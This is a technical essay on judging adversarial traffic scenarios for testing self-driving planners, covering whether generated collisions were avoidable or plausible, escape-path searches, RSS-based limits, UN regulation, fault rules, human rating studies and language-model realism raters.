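The closing speed is 10 m/s. Suppose that the driver starts to react when the other car enters the lane, and then brakes at 7 m/s², close to the limit of grip on dry asphalt. An ideal driver with no delay needs a gap of 7.1 m to avoid the collision, and a human with a delay of 0.75 s needs 14.6 m. The gap is 10 m, so the ideal driver avoids the collision, while the human hits the other car at a closing speed of about 8 m/s. Any delay above 0.29 s leads to a collision.

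Modest changes to the assumptions can reverse either result.

| Assumption changed | Gap the ideal driver needs | Gap the human needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 m | 14.6 m |
| Driver reacts when the car starts to move sideways | 1.9 m | 9.4 m |
| Wet road, braking at 4.9 m/s² | 10.2 m | 17.7 m |
| Ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s instead of 20 m/s | 1.8 m | 5.5 m |

In the second row, the car is 1.8 m wide, starts in the middle of its lane and makes the gentlest possible 1.5 s lane change. It crosses the lane line about half a second after it starts the lane change, which is enough time for the human driver to avoid the collision. Even the ideal driver crashes on the wet road.

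The last row concerns the time before the cut-in. A careful driver might well slow down before passing a lane of much slower cars. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes a safety model that includes such defensive driving, with comfortable early braking to avoid hard braking later. By that standard, the collision was avoidable, and the car should have approached at less than 20 m/s.

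The formula also leaves out steering. A car that accelerates sideways at 7 m/s² moves 2 m, about its own width, in 0.76 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, swerving this far takes 7.6 m of the gap, slightly more than braking. At 20 m/s, swerving takes 15 m and braking takes 29 m. Calculations based on braking alone therefore underestimate an ideal driver's ability to avoid a collision at high closing speeds, if the space to the side is free.

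### Searching for an escape path

After generating a collision, STRIVE runs a second search for a path that would have prevented it. This search keeps the other vehicles on their trajectories from the attack and adjusts the ego vehicle's latent vector so that the ego vehicle avoids collisions and its motion stays likely under the traffic prior. If the search fails, Rempe and colleagues discard the scenario.

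The search found a way to avoid 82.4% of the collisions with the replay ego and 86.8% of those with the rule-based planner. In the 139 scenes where both STRIVE and the Bicycle baseline caused a collision, it found a way to avoid 83.5% of STRIVE's and 73.4% of Bicycle's, a difference of 14 collisions.

The search uses the adversary's whole path from the start, which gives its driver an advantage that even the ideal driver lacks. In the example, the ego vehicle could begin braking at 2 m/s² three seconds before the car enters its lane. At the cut-in, it would then be 6 m/s slower and 9 m further back, with a gap of 19 m and a closing speed of only 4 m/s. A driver who sees the traffic unfold might have no reason to brake so early. Finding an escape path therefore shows that the collision could have been avoided, but not that a driver could have known to take that path.

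The search can also miss ways to avoid a collision. It improves one path step by step and can get stuck before it finds a safe one, and the prior penalises emergency braking because recorded drivers rarely needed it. So some of the 13% to 18% of collisions for which it found no solution may have been avoidable. The published rates do not measure the size of either error.

### Learning where an escape exists

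A check after the attack comes too late to save the effort spent on hopeless scenarios. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, instead train the adversary to avoid creating them. They use a function $h(s)$ that is positive when the ego vehicle is too close to another vehicle and negative otherwise. The value of a situation is the worst $h$ that the best possible driver would have to accept from then on:

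$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t} h(s_t).$$

The largest feasible region consists of all situations with $V^*(s) \le 0$. These are exactly the situations in which at least one way of driving keeps the ego vehicle clear of the others. If the adversary in the example holds its speed and the ego vehicle can only brake, the boundary of the region lies at a gap of 7.1 m plus whatever distance counts as too close.

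By this definition, the region depends on what the best possible driver could do, not on any particular planner. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as dependent on the controller, which is wrong about the definition but partly right about the learned version. Chen and colleagues train a network on safe and unsafe trajectories that they collected with several driving algorithms, because runs with a single planner would reveal only part of the region. If none of those algorithms swerved in a certain situation, the network has little basis for learning that swerving would have helped.

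The training rule introduces another error. It estimates $V^*$ from the values of the recorded actions and gives more weight to low, safe values. Suppose that the data for one situation contain two equally common actions: braking, with a value of −1, and carrying on, with a value of $M$. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate is

$$V = -0.9 + 0.1\,M.$$

For $M = 5$ the result is −0.4, and the situation correctly counts as feasible. For $M = 20$ it is 1.1, and the same situation counts as infeasible, although braking would have prevented the collision. These values are invented, but Chen and colleagues have to choose both the weight and the penalty for coming too close.

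The network then guides the adversary's training. When the ego vehicle is inside the region and will remain there at the next step, the adversary learns from its reward for attacking. Otherwise it learns to reduce the danger. In the tests, an adversary trained without this restraint produced the most severe near misses, but FREA's adversary still produced more near misses than ordinary simulated traffic. The function $h$ measures only the distance to other vehicles, so a driver who escapes by leaving the road counts as safe.

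### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and ScenePilot

A physical formula can replace the learned region. Ruan and colleagues start from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules published by the company Mobileye. One rule gives the distance that a following car must keep from the car ahead. It assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, and that the following car accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes only moderately. With $v_r$ for the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ for that of the front car, the distance is

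$$d_{\text{RSS}} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $a$ is the rear car's acceleration during the delay $\rho$, $b_{\min}$ is the braking it must at least achieve afterwards, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking of the front car.

The RSS distance is 41 m for the speeds in the example, with a delay of 0.75 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 7 m/s² for both cars. The cut-in leaves a quarter of that distance. But RSS distances are safety margins, and a car with less room can usually still avoid a crash.

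Ruan and colleagues want to know when it no longer can. They set the reaction time to zero and let both cars brake at their maximum rates, $a_r$ for the rear car and $a_f$ for the front car. Two cars travelling in the same direction then need a gap of

$$d_{\text{limit}} = \max\!\left[\frac{v_r^2}{2a_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f},\; \frac{(v_r - v_f)^2}{2(a_r - a_f)}\right].$$

The first term is the difference between the two stopping distances. The second is how much the gap shrinks before the two cars reach the same speed, and it matters only if the rear car can brake harder than the front car. If the front car does not brake, the second term gives the ideal driver's 7.1 m.

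Ruan and colleagues set the ego vehicle's maximum braking at 3.0 m/s² and the adversary's at 4.0 m/s², both much lower than a real car's limit. Because the ego vehicle is assumed to brake so weakly, it needs 16.7 m in the example even if the adversary holds its speed. The formula also assumes that the adversary brakes as hard as it can, which raises the distance to 54 m.

ScenePilot computes a limit of this kind along the road and another across it, and then gives credit for evasive movement. On each axis $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the free distance between the vehicles and $\ell_i$ the extra distance that an evasive move could create before contact. The score combines the two relative shortfalls:

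$$r_i = \frac{\max(0,\; d_i^{\text{limit}} - \Delta_i - \ell_i)}{d_i^{\text{limit}}}, \qquad \sigma = 1 - \sqrt{r_x^2 + r_y^2}.$$

Ruan and colleagues treat a frame with $\sigma < 0$ as one in which no combination of braking and steering can prevent a collision.

ScenePilot's score classifies the cut-in as physically unsolvable, although a car that brakes at 7 m/s² without delay would avoid the crash. When the adversary crosses the lane line, it is moving sideways at about 3.3 m/s and is 0.85 m from the ego vehicle's side. ScenePilot limits the adversary's sideways deceleration to 1.5 m/s², so it would need 3.5 m to stop moving sideways. The shortfall is about 0.76 across the road and 0.81 along it, which makes $\sigma$ roughly −0.1.

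The generator combines $\sigma$ with a network that estimates how likely the planner is to crash, and searches for scenarios in which this risk is high while $\sigma$ stays above a threshold $\varepsilon$. Whenever $\sigma$ falls below $\varepsilon$ in the current or next frame, the training objective is only to raise $\sigma$. If the generator used the average of $\sigma$ over the run instead, a long harmless stretch could offset a short one in which the planner could not avoid a crash.

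Ruan and colleagues vary the threshold during training, and the collision rate falls as the ego vehicle gets more room to escape.

| Threshold $\varepsilon$ | Collision rate in training |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 37.6% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | 7.0% |
| 0.35 | 0% |

Ruan and colleagues compared the finished scenarios with those of ChatScene, which generates scenarios as code. ScenePilot caused a collision in 89.3% of runs and ChatScene in 83.1%. ScenePilot also had a smaller share of frames with a negative $\sigma$, which they take as evidence that its collisions depend less on physically impossible situations. But ScenePilot's training, unlike ChatScene's, pushed $\sigma$ up, so its better score on this measure is not surprising.

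The comparison also omits the last 0.8 s before each collision. Some cut-off is reasonable because every crash has a point after which it cannot be avoided. For the ideal driver at a closing speed of 10 m/s, that point comes 0.71 s before the cars would touch without braking. However, if an adversary makes a crash unavoidable by swerving into the ego vehicle's path 0.7 s before contact, the comparison omits the entire swerve. A more independent check would run a reference driver with realistic brakes against both sets of scenarios, starting when each attack begins.

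### Human reference drivers in regulation

Regulators generally compare automated vehicles with a human driver instead of an ideal one. Under UN Regulation No. 157, approved in 2021, a lane-keeping system that takes over the whole driving task for part of a journey must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation uses simulations of a skilled and attentive human driver in three types of scenario to identify preventable collisions. The tester's choice of scenario parameters affects the result, and the size of the effect depends on the driver model and the test criterion.

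"Foreseeable" means that the situation can be expected in traffic. "Preventable" is a separate condition that depends on what a driver could have done about it.

For cut-ins, the regulation also sets a minimum time to collision as the other car enters the lane. In the original text, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

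provided that the other car's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand. This is the time that a driver would need who reacts in 0.35 s and brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s it is 1.18 s, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 m. The example leaves one second, so this clause would not require the system to avoid the collision. At a gap of 13 m it would, although a human with a delay of 0.75 s would still crash. The original regulation applied up to 60 km/h, below the ego vehicle's 72 km/h, but an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

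A fixed threshold ignores differences between drivers. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead uses simulation to estimate the probability that a skilled and attentive driver could not avoid a collision. If reaction delays in the example were normally distributed with a mean of 0.75 s and a standard deviation of 0.2 s, about 1% of drivers would avoid the collision. At a gap of 15 m the share would be 57%, and at 20 m almost all drivers would avoid it. These shares depend on the assumed driver, and the paper leaves open whether its model of human behaviour is appropriate.

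The UN's work on a broader regulation for automated driving systems uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark. "Careful" can demand more than "skilled and attentive", because it can include slowing down before anything has happened. In the example, slowing down early reduces the distance the driver needs from 14.6 m to 5.5 m.

Waymo's reference model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Its response time depends on how quickly evidence of the conflict builds up, so it responds faster to an abrupt cut-in than to a gradual one. This suits the example better than a fixed delay, but it makes the result depend on the exact sideways movement, which many descriptions of a cut-in leave out.

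### Who was at fault

Other studies classify collisions by fault, which requires no reference driver. Broadly, the nuPlan benchmark's rules count the ego vehicle as at fault if it drives into something with its front, but not if another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is standing still.

*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (Li, Ye et al., 2025) applies these rules to Nexus-Ω, which steers an existing diffusion model towards physically consistent and, if desired, adversarial traffic. The ego vehicles tested included a replay ego and one that holds its velocity.

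| Ego vehicle | Traffic | At-fault collisions | Not-at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded | 0.02% | 0.97% |
| Replay | Nexus-Ω, adversarial | 19.50% | 4.47% |
| Constant velocity | Recorded | 8.00% | 10.35% |
| Constant velocity | Nexus-Ω, adversarial | 17.25% | 6.34% |

In adversarial traffic, the replay ego was at fault in 81% of its collisions and the constant-velocity ego in 73%. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks expose failures relevant to the planner rather than uninformative passive crashes. The shares are high partly because the attack is designed to respond to the ego vehicle's avoidance constraint, which applies only in the area for which the ego vehicle is responsible.

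Fault is also a poor substitute for avoidability. The replay ego's 19.50% describes only where the vehicles touched, not a driver's decisions. In the sudden cut-in, the front of the ego vehicle hits the rear of the adversary, so a rule based on contact would blame the ego vehicle, even though the human with a 0.75 s delay could not have prevented the crash.

Conversely, the ego vehicle can be not at fault under the rules in a collision it could have avoided. If its planner brakes hard for no reason, the car behind may run into it, whereas any driver who had kept going would have avoided the collision. A developer who counts only at-fault collisions would miss this weakness.

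### Avoidable and plausible are separate properties

Both plausible and implausible scenarios can lead to either avoidable or unavoidable collisions. For example, the ego vehicle may be waiting at a red light behind another car when a driver looking at a phone approaches from behind at 15 m/s and does not brake. Even an ideal driver in the ego vehicle could not prevent the collision, because there is nowhere to go. But the other driver's behavior is plausible, and crashes like this happen regularly.

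| | Avoidable for an attentive human | Unavoidable even for the ideal driver |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | A car changes lanes gradually 40 m ahead | A distracted driver hits the waiting ego vehicle from behind |
| **Implausible** | A car jumps sideways by a whole lane in 0.1 s, 200 m ahead | A car makes the same jump 5 m ahead, with a closing speed of 10 m/s |

Generated scenarios with more usual driving can also have more avoidable collisions. STRIVE's adversaries drove more gently than Bicycle's, and more of their collisions had an escape path. Abrupt manoeuvres are less usual and harder to react to, so a generator that reduces abruptness tends to improve both properties. But this is only a tendency, so a tester cannot infer one property from the other.

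STRIVE discards collisions for which it finds no solution. Of its crash types, crashes from behind most often had none. Rempe and colleagues point out that the cause is often a negligent driver in the following car, not undesirable behaviour by the planner. Discarding these scenarios would therefore leave realistic crashes out of an estimate of how often the vehicle will crash.

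## Ratings by people and by language models

Researchers can also assess a scenario by showing it to people and asking whether it looks like real traffic. Viewers can notice things that the calculated measures miss, such as a manoeuvre that no driver would have a reason to make. But their answers depend on what researchers ask and show them. *Trajeform* (2026), a paper on simulated crowds, warns that the results of user studies in that field depend heavily on the study design, the participants' experience and visual details such as clothing and body animation.

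### What raters take "realistic" to mean

Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, had 50 people watch a simulated self-driving car on a screen and in a virtual-reality headset, which showed the car from outside and from the driver's seat. Some tests included obstacles or other vehicles, but none included an adversary. After the tests in each of two simulators, the participants rated the realism of the scenarios from 1 to 5 and gave their reasons, which the researchers sorted by subject.

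| Subject of the comment | Made it more realistic | Made it less realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Look of cars, landscape and weather | 32 | 14 |
| Physical motion and crashes | 16 | 11 |
| Position, size and number of objects | 11 | 14 |
| Feeling of being there | 16 | 2 |
| Shape and surface of the road | 9 | 5 |
| Traffic rules and sensible driving | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 0 | 1 |

Of the 141 comments, 46 concern appearance and 10 concern traffic rules and sensible driving. One participant objected to the grass and the horizon. If a study of adversaries asks only how realistic a scene is, participants may therefore base much of their answer on the graphics. Participants aged 18 to 30 also rated realism 17% higher than older ones, so two studies that recruit different age groups could get different scores for the same scenarios.

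Some studies deliberately collect ratings of appearance. *SafeMVDrive* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) turns generated trajectories into video from several car-mounted cameras. In its user study of video quality, videos made from the original, harmless trajectories scored 0.633 for naturalness, those from the complete SafeMVDrive system scored 0.560, and those made directly from collision trajectories scored 0.207.

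The video generator cannot render collisions convincingly, so SafeMVDrive first computes a collision and then changes the ego vehicle's path until it escapes, leaving the adversary's path unchanged. The complete system also selects the adversary differently, but much of the rise in score from 0.207 to 0.560 probably comes from removing the crash. The scores are therefore not evidence that the adversary drives like a human.

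### What the view hides

An overhead animation shows gaps and lanes clearly but does not show forces. For example, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the sudden cut-in stays within the tyres' grip if the sideways acceleration and deceleration are constant, but exceeds it if the steering is smooth. The two paths are never more than 12 cm apart, so hardly anyone could tell from a video which one a real car could drive.

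A view from inside a vehicle makes closing speeds easier to feel but hides much of the surrounding traffic. In *Heter-Sim* (2018), 28 people judged simulated traffic from a road user's position and found the Heter-Sim traffic more plausible than an earlier method's. In the virtual-reality study, the headset made no significant difference to how safe the car seemed ($p = 0.16$), although several participants commented that the driver's seat felt real. Birchler and colleagues collected realism ratings once per simulator rather than once per view, so these ratings cannot show how much the view matters.

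### Choosing the more human of two adversaries

Rowe and colleagues used a narrower question to compare their generator, CtRL-Sim, with CAT. They made 271 pairs of videos. Both videos in a pair started from the same conditions and used the same planner, but one had a CtRL-Sim adversary and the other a CAT adversary. Twenty-four volunteers saw the videos in random order, with the adversary in pink, and chose the one in which it behaved more like a human driver. They could also choose a tie. The researchers did not mark the planner's vehicle because they found that marking it drew attention away from the adversary.

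CtRL-Sim won 123 times and CAT 69 times, with 79 ties. Without the ties, CtRL-Sim won 64% of 192 decisions. A sign test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if each decision were a coin toss:

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=123}^{192} \binom{192}{k}\, 2^{-192} \approx 0.0001.$$

Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval for CtRL-Sim's share is about 57% to 71%. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the share falls to 60%.

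The test assumes that the decisions were independent, but the published numbers don't show whether they were. Each volunteer was supposed to judge 30 pairs, which would give 720 judgements, but the tally contains 271. The tally may record one combined verdict per pair, or most volunteers may have stopped early.

If the 271 are individual votes, each volunteer cast about eight that were not ties. Someone who dislikes one of CAT's habits will vote against CAT repeatedly, so eight votes from one person carry less information than one vote each from eight people. If the correlation between a volunteer's votes is 0.3, $p$ rises to about 0.03. One test in *Heter-Sim* has the same problem. Its 55 degrees of freedom imply 56 ratings, but only 28 people took part.

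If each of the 271 verdicts combines several people's judgments, the 64% may overstate how strongly individuals preferred CtRL-Sim. For example, suppose three people judge each pair independently and the majority decides. If each person has a 60% chance of preferring CtRL-Sim, it wins about 65% of the pairs.

A more serious difficulty is that viewers may have preferred CtRL-Sim because its videos contained fewer crashes. CAT's adversary hits the planner almost twice as often as the further-trained CtRL-Sim adversary (61.4% against 33.8%). If the study used that version of CtRL-Sim on similar scenes, and the two outcomes in a pair were independent, 41% of pairs would show a crash only in the CAT video and 13% only in the CtRL-Sim video. A viewer who always picked the video without a crash, and otherwise chose a tie, would prefer CtRL-Sim in 76% of the choices that weren't ties. A dislike of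 crashes could therefore produce the whole result, even if both adversaries drove equally like humans until the last moment. Comparing only pairs in which both adversaries crashed, or neither did, would test this.

Rowe and colleagues call the result convincing but less conclusive than their pilot study, whose figures they do not give. A preference is relative, so CtRL-Sim could win 64% of the decisions whether both adversaries look human or both look absurd.

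Recorded or human-driven vehicles would provide a reference. *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024) describes a suitable set-up for cut-ins, in which two linked driving simulators put two vehicles on the same virtual road. A person drives the vehicle that keeps its lane, and either a person or a driver model drives the one that cuts in. The video study had 92 participants, of whom 6% had never driven and 46% had driven for less than three years. If viewers chose the model's cut-in over a human's about half the time, they evidently could not tell the two apart.

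### Ratings on a five-point scale

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, asked for absolute ratings instead. Their generator, PToP, uses Stein variational gradient descent to search for dangerous starting positions. This method moves several candidates at once towards situations where a learned model predicts danger, and pushes them apart so they do not all find the same hazard. Existing methods such as KING then control the road users during the run.

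Thirty experienced drivers with valid licences, recruited online, watched 12 randomly selected videos. They rated how realistic the surrounding vehicles' trajectories were, from "very unrealistic" (1) to "very realistic" (5). This question focuses raters on motion rather than graphics. It may miss part of the behaviour because it covers only vehicles, and several of the hazards Liang and colleagues describe come from cyclists or pedestrians.

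Every video had a median rating above 3, the neutral value, and only video 8 had a mean below 3. Taken literally, these figures mean that the drivers were sharply divided about video 8. A median above 3 requires at least 15 of the 30 ratings to be 4 or 5, so the rest must average less than 2 to keep the mean below 3. If the median was exactly 3, the drivers may have been less divided.

Only drivers who gave a rating below neutral had to explain it. In video 3, two surrounding vehicles change lanes at the same time and collide, and one driver wrote that this would not happen in the real world. Another complained that the vehicles in video 12 were constantly changing lanes. Liang and colleagues treat both ratings as outliers but accept that the generator's realism needs improvement. They describe no comparison videos, so it is unclear how recorded traffic would have scored in the same simulator.

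Twelve videos are also too few to rule out a substantial share of implausible scenarios. Even if all 12 were plausible, up to 22% of the generator's output could be implausible, at 95% confidence. The ratings are a better measure of typical output than of the worst cases, which may be the scenarios that make a planner crash.

### How much the raters agree

Two raters can agree by chance. If both call 90% of videos realistic without watching them, they agree in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of cases. Kappa statistics correct for this:

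$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters actually agree in 85% of cases, $\kappa$ is only 0.17. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. A weighted version counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5.

Liang and colleagues report a weighted Fleiss' kappa of 0.714, which they call substantial agreement. If the weights are based on squared differences, kappa is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between videos, so 0.714 means that the drivers largely agreed on which videos were more realistic. Kappa would be equally high if they agreed that most of the videos were unrealistic.

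The value of 0.714 is surprisingly high for ratings that mostly lie in the upper half of the scale. If the averages of the 12 videos were spread evenly from 3 to 4.5, reaching this value with squared weights would require the ratings of each video to have a standard deviation of only about 0.3. This would happen if nine out of ten drivers gave the same rating and the tenth differed by one point. Thirty strangers rarely agree that closely, and a division over video 8 would require even closer agreement on the other videos. A different choice of weights or of the correction for chance might explain the value.

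Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may all share the same mistaken belief about what happens in traffic, especially about rare events.

### Judging events that raters have never seen

Drivers can learn little from their own experience about how often very rare behaviour occurs. If, as assumed earlier, a car meets a slower vehicle in the next lane once every two miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has 5,000 such encounters. If one encounter in 10,000 leads to a sudden cut-in, the driver sees one every two years and may well remember it, but at one in a million the driver would see one every 200 years. Thirty drivers with ten years of experience each would have seen one or two between them, and could not tell from experience whether such a cut-in happens once in a million encounters or once in a hundred million.

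Raters must therefore rely on something other than frequency, such as whether they can imagine a reason for the manoeuvre. This can be useful, since most people understand how a driver looking at a phone can hit someone, even though few have been hit that way. It can also mislead them. The driver who rejected video 3 may never have seen two cars collide while changing lanes at the same time, but this can happen whenever neither driver notices the other in time.

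Knowing how a scene ends may also affect its plausibility rating. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it, and it could raise the rating by making a crash seem a natural consequence of what came before. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, and it could lower the rating by making the adversary seem unlike any sensible driver. For example, a viewer may consider a lane change reckless or deliberate if it ends in a crash, but ordinary if the other car brakes in time.

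Researchers can measure this effect by showing the full video to some raters and a shortened one to others. For the cut-in, the shortened video would end when the adversary enters the ego vehicle's lane, one second before the two vehicles would collide if neither braked. Any difference between the two groups' ratings of the lane change would come from seeing what happened afterwards.

Another check would be to have raters judge real crashes redrawn in the same style as the generated ones. If they called 30% of the generated crashes and 25% of the real ones unrealistic, most of their objections would be to crashes in general.

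### Human ratings beside automatic scores

Some studies report both people's ratings and how far the generated motion is from recorded driving, so the two can be roughly compared. People preferred CtRL-Sim to CAT, although the further-trained CtRL-Sim adversary's motion was almost as far from recorded driving as CAT's. The raters may have noticed something that histograms of speed and acceleration don't show, such as whether the adversary reacted to the planner, or they may just have noticed fewer crashes.

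Human and automatic scores agree better for SafeMVDrive's videos. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match. FID was 16.3 for videos made from the original trajectories, 20.6 for SafeMVDrive's videos and 23.3 for videos made directly from collision trajectories. The order was the same in the user study. But two unrelated scores would put three sets of videos in the same order one time in six, and both scores concern appearance.

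In the virtual-reality study, Birchler and colleagues compared perceived safety with a standard automatic check, which fails a test if the car leaves its lane. Participants felt that the failed tests were less safe. Among those tests, they felt much less safe when there were obstacles, which don't affect the check's result. The check therefore reflects only part of what people consider dangerous. This result concerns the safety of the ego vehicle, but a plausibility score could be incomplete in the same way.

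Comparing scene by scene would be more informative than comparing averages. For each of the 271 CtRL-Sim pairs, one could compute which adversary had the lower acceleration, the more likely path or the smaller distance from recorded driving, and count how often people chose that adversary. If a measure predicted their choices even when both adversaries crashed, that would be some evidence that it captures what people mean by human driving.

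### Language models as raters

Human studies are too slow for a generator that produces thousands of scenarios. In *Reality Bites*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether large language models could judge realism instead of people. They took 64 scenarios from DeepScenario, a public collection, each involving the ego vehicle and one other. Each prompt described the road and the weather in words and listed the position, rotation, velocity and angular velocity of both vehicles every half second. They then asked the model whether the scenario was realistic.

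The researchers also made 512 variants by raising or lowering one of the other vehicle's four properties by 1% throughout the scenario. They assumed that all 576 scenarios were realistic, and asked each model about each scenario ten times. GPT-3.5 answered "realistic" in 79.5% of cases, Llama2-13B in 65.7% and Mistral-7B in 47.0%.

To measure robustness, they compared each original with each of its variants. If a model calls the original realistic $a$ times out of ten and the variant $b$ times, the score is

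$$R = \frac{a+b}{2} + \min(a,b) - |a-b| = (a + b) - 1.5\,|a-b|.$$

The score ranges from −5 to 20. In the second form, the first term raises the score when a model answers "realistic", and the second lowers it when the model changes its answer. A model that always answers "realistic" scores 20, while one that always answers "unrealistic" scores 0, although neither changes its answer.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, turned the method into a tool called DriveRLR and applied it to newer models. The last column gives the average change $|a-b|$, which neither paper reports. It is derived from each model's average score and acceptance rate, assuming the model accepted originals and variants equally often.

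| Model | Answered "realistic" | Robustness score | Average change, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5% | 12.59 | 2.2 |
| Llama2-13B | 65.7% | 9.48 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0% | 5.60 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3% | 10.74 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.7% | 12.37 | 2.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 12.90 | 1.2 |

By this calculation, GPT-5's answers changed the least of all six models. Wu and colleagues describe it as the weakest of the three newer models, but its score is low because it rated more scenarios as unrealistic.

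Those answers count as errors only because the researchers assumed every scenario was realistic. The scenarios came from a reinforcement-learning generator rather than recorded traffic. The generator worked under constraints, such as a safe distance between a newly placed vehicle and the others. If some of the scenarios are unrealistic, GPT-5 may have been right to reject them.

A model that ignored the scenarios and answered "realistic" at random in 79.5% of cases, the same rate as GPT-3.5, would have an average robustness score of about 13.8. That is higher than GPT-3.5's 12.59 and the score of any model in the table.

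A stable rating is also undesirable when a small numerical change matters. The variants multiply map coordinates by 0.99 or 1.01, so the shift depends on how far the vehicle is from the map's origin. In one published prompt, the other vehicle starts at −273.2 on the first axis, so a 1% change moves it by about 2.7 units. If the units are metres, the same shift could reduce the gap in the cut-in example from 10 m to 7.3 m, just above the 7.1 m that an ideal driver needs. Wu and colleagues replayed all 512 variants and judged them still realistic, so the standard for evaluating the language models depends partly on the researchers' own ratings.

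To measure accuracy, a tester would also need scenarios known to be implausible, such as a car that jumps sideways by a whole lane in 0.1 s. On a collection with only plausible scenarios, a useful model that accepts 80% of plausible scenarios and 20% of implausible ones has the same success rate as a model that accepts 80% of both, even though the second model's ratings provide no information about plausibility.

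Wu and colleagues suggest that a generator could use DriveRLR's score as an objective, to make its scenarios more realistic. The search would then favour any scenario that the language model rates as realistic, including those it rates wrongly. With positions given only every half second, for example, a jump that lasts 0.1 s could look like a fast but continuous movement.

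## Whether a failure reveals a planner fault or an implausible adversary

Papers on adversarial scenarios usually lead with the share of runs in which the planner crashed. One argument is that developers should discard implausible and unavoidable crashes before counting. The opposing argument is that a plausibility filter discards many of the crashes that matter most.

### The argument for filtering

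1. A developer tests a planner to find out what to change in it.
2. A crash gives a reason to change something only if the situation can arise in traffic and a better planner would have coped.
3. Many generated crashes fail at least one of these conditions.
4. A collision rate counts every crash equally.
5. So a generator with a higher collision rate has not necessarily found more planner faults.

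Ruan and colleagues argue that if no braking or steering could have prevented a crash, it is unclear whether the crash reveals a deficiency in the planner. Rempe and colleagues give the example of an ego vehicle squeezed by several cars, a scenario from which a developer learns nothing about the planner. In *Challenger* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues apply the argument as a rule. Their system adds an aggressive vehicle to a recorded scene and renders the result as camera video. It keeps the scene only if the ego vehicle could still follow its recorded path safely.

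Suppose generator A makes a planner crash in 60 of 100 runs, and 12 of these crashes meet both conditions. Generator B causes 30 crashes in 100 runs, of which 18 meet them. B has found more faults even though its collision rate is half of A's.

Even an unavoidable crash can distinguish good planners from bad ones. In a sudden cut-in with a gap of 10 m, a planner that brakes at 7 m/s² after 0.5 s hits the other car at a closing speed of 5.5 m/s. One that brakes equally hard after 0.75 s hits it at 8.1 m/s, and one that never brakes hits it at 10 m/s. A tester who discards the scene because an attentive human would have crashed misses this difference in impact speed, which affects how badly people are hurt.

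Raw collision rates are good enough for comparing two planners if both face the same generated scenes. If 20 of 100 scenes make every planner crash, they add 20 percentage points to both rates and leave the difference unchanged. This doesn't work if the generator searches for new attacks on each planner, because a better planner can then face less plausible attacks, as in the CAT example, and a larger share of its collisions can be artefacts.

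### The argument against filtering

1. Models of ordinary driving learn from logs that contain almost no crashes.
2. In most real crashes, somebody does something that these logs rarely contain.
3. A filter based on such a model therefore rejects real crash behaviour along with absurd behaviour.
4. A defect in the planner is real no matter how unlikely the attack that exposed it.
5. So filtering by plausibility removes genuine faults.

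Rempe and colleagues accepted part of this argument when they relaxed STRIVE's traffic prior for the likely adversary, because a strong prior made collisions hard to produce. Stoler and colleagues also acted on it when they stopped penalising RCG's adversaries for leaving the road, which drivers in real crashes often do.

In an example from *Challenger*, a car cuts in from the left, and UniAD, a learned driving model, carries on as if the car would stay in its lane. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the rarity of such manoeuvres in the training data. A traffic prior trained on the same kind of log would assign the cut-in a low probability for the same reason, so a filter based on that prior would tend to remove situations that the planner never learned to handle.

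The argument applies to likelihood and distance from recorded driving, but much less to physical limits. No real crash begins with a car jumping sideways by a lane width in 0.1 s, so a filter that removes such jumps loses no real crash behaviour. The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because the most common unsafe behaviour in the crash videos used for RCG was continuing without reacting, which may look ordinary until shortly before impact.

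The fourth premise needs a condition, since a defect matters only if some possible behaviour triggers it. Suppose a planner ignores cars in the next lane until they have crossed the line. A 0.1 s jump would expose this defect, but so would a three-second lane change. A tester can check whether the defect matters by making the attack gradually milder until the planner avoids a crash. If the planner still crashes when the cut-in takes three seconds, the defect is relevant in ordinary traffic. If it avoids crashing whenever the cut-in takes longer than 1.6 s, the original crash shows only that the planner fails at the limit of what a car can do.

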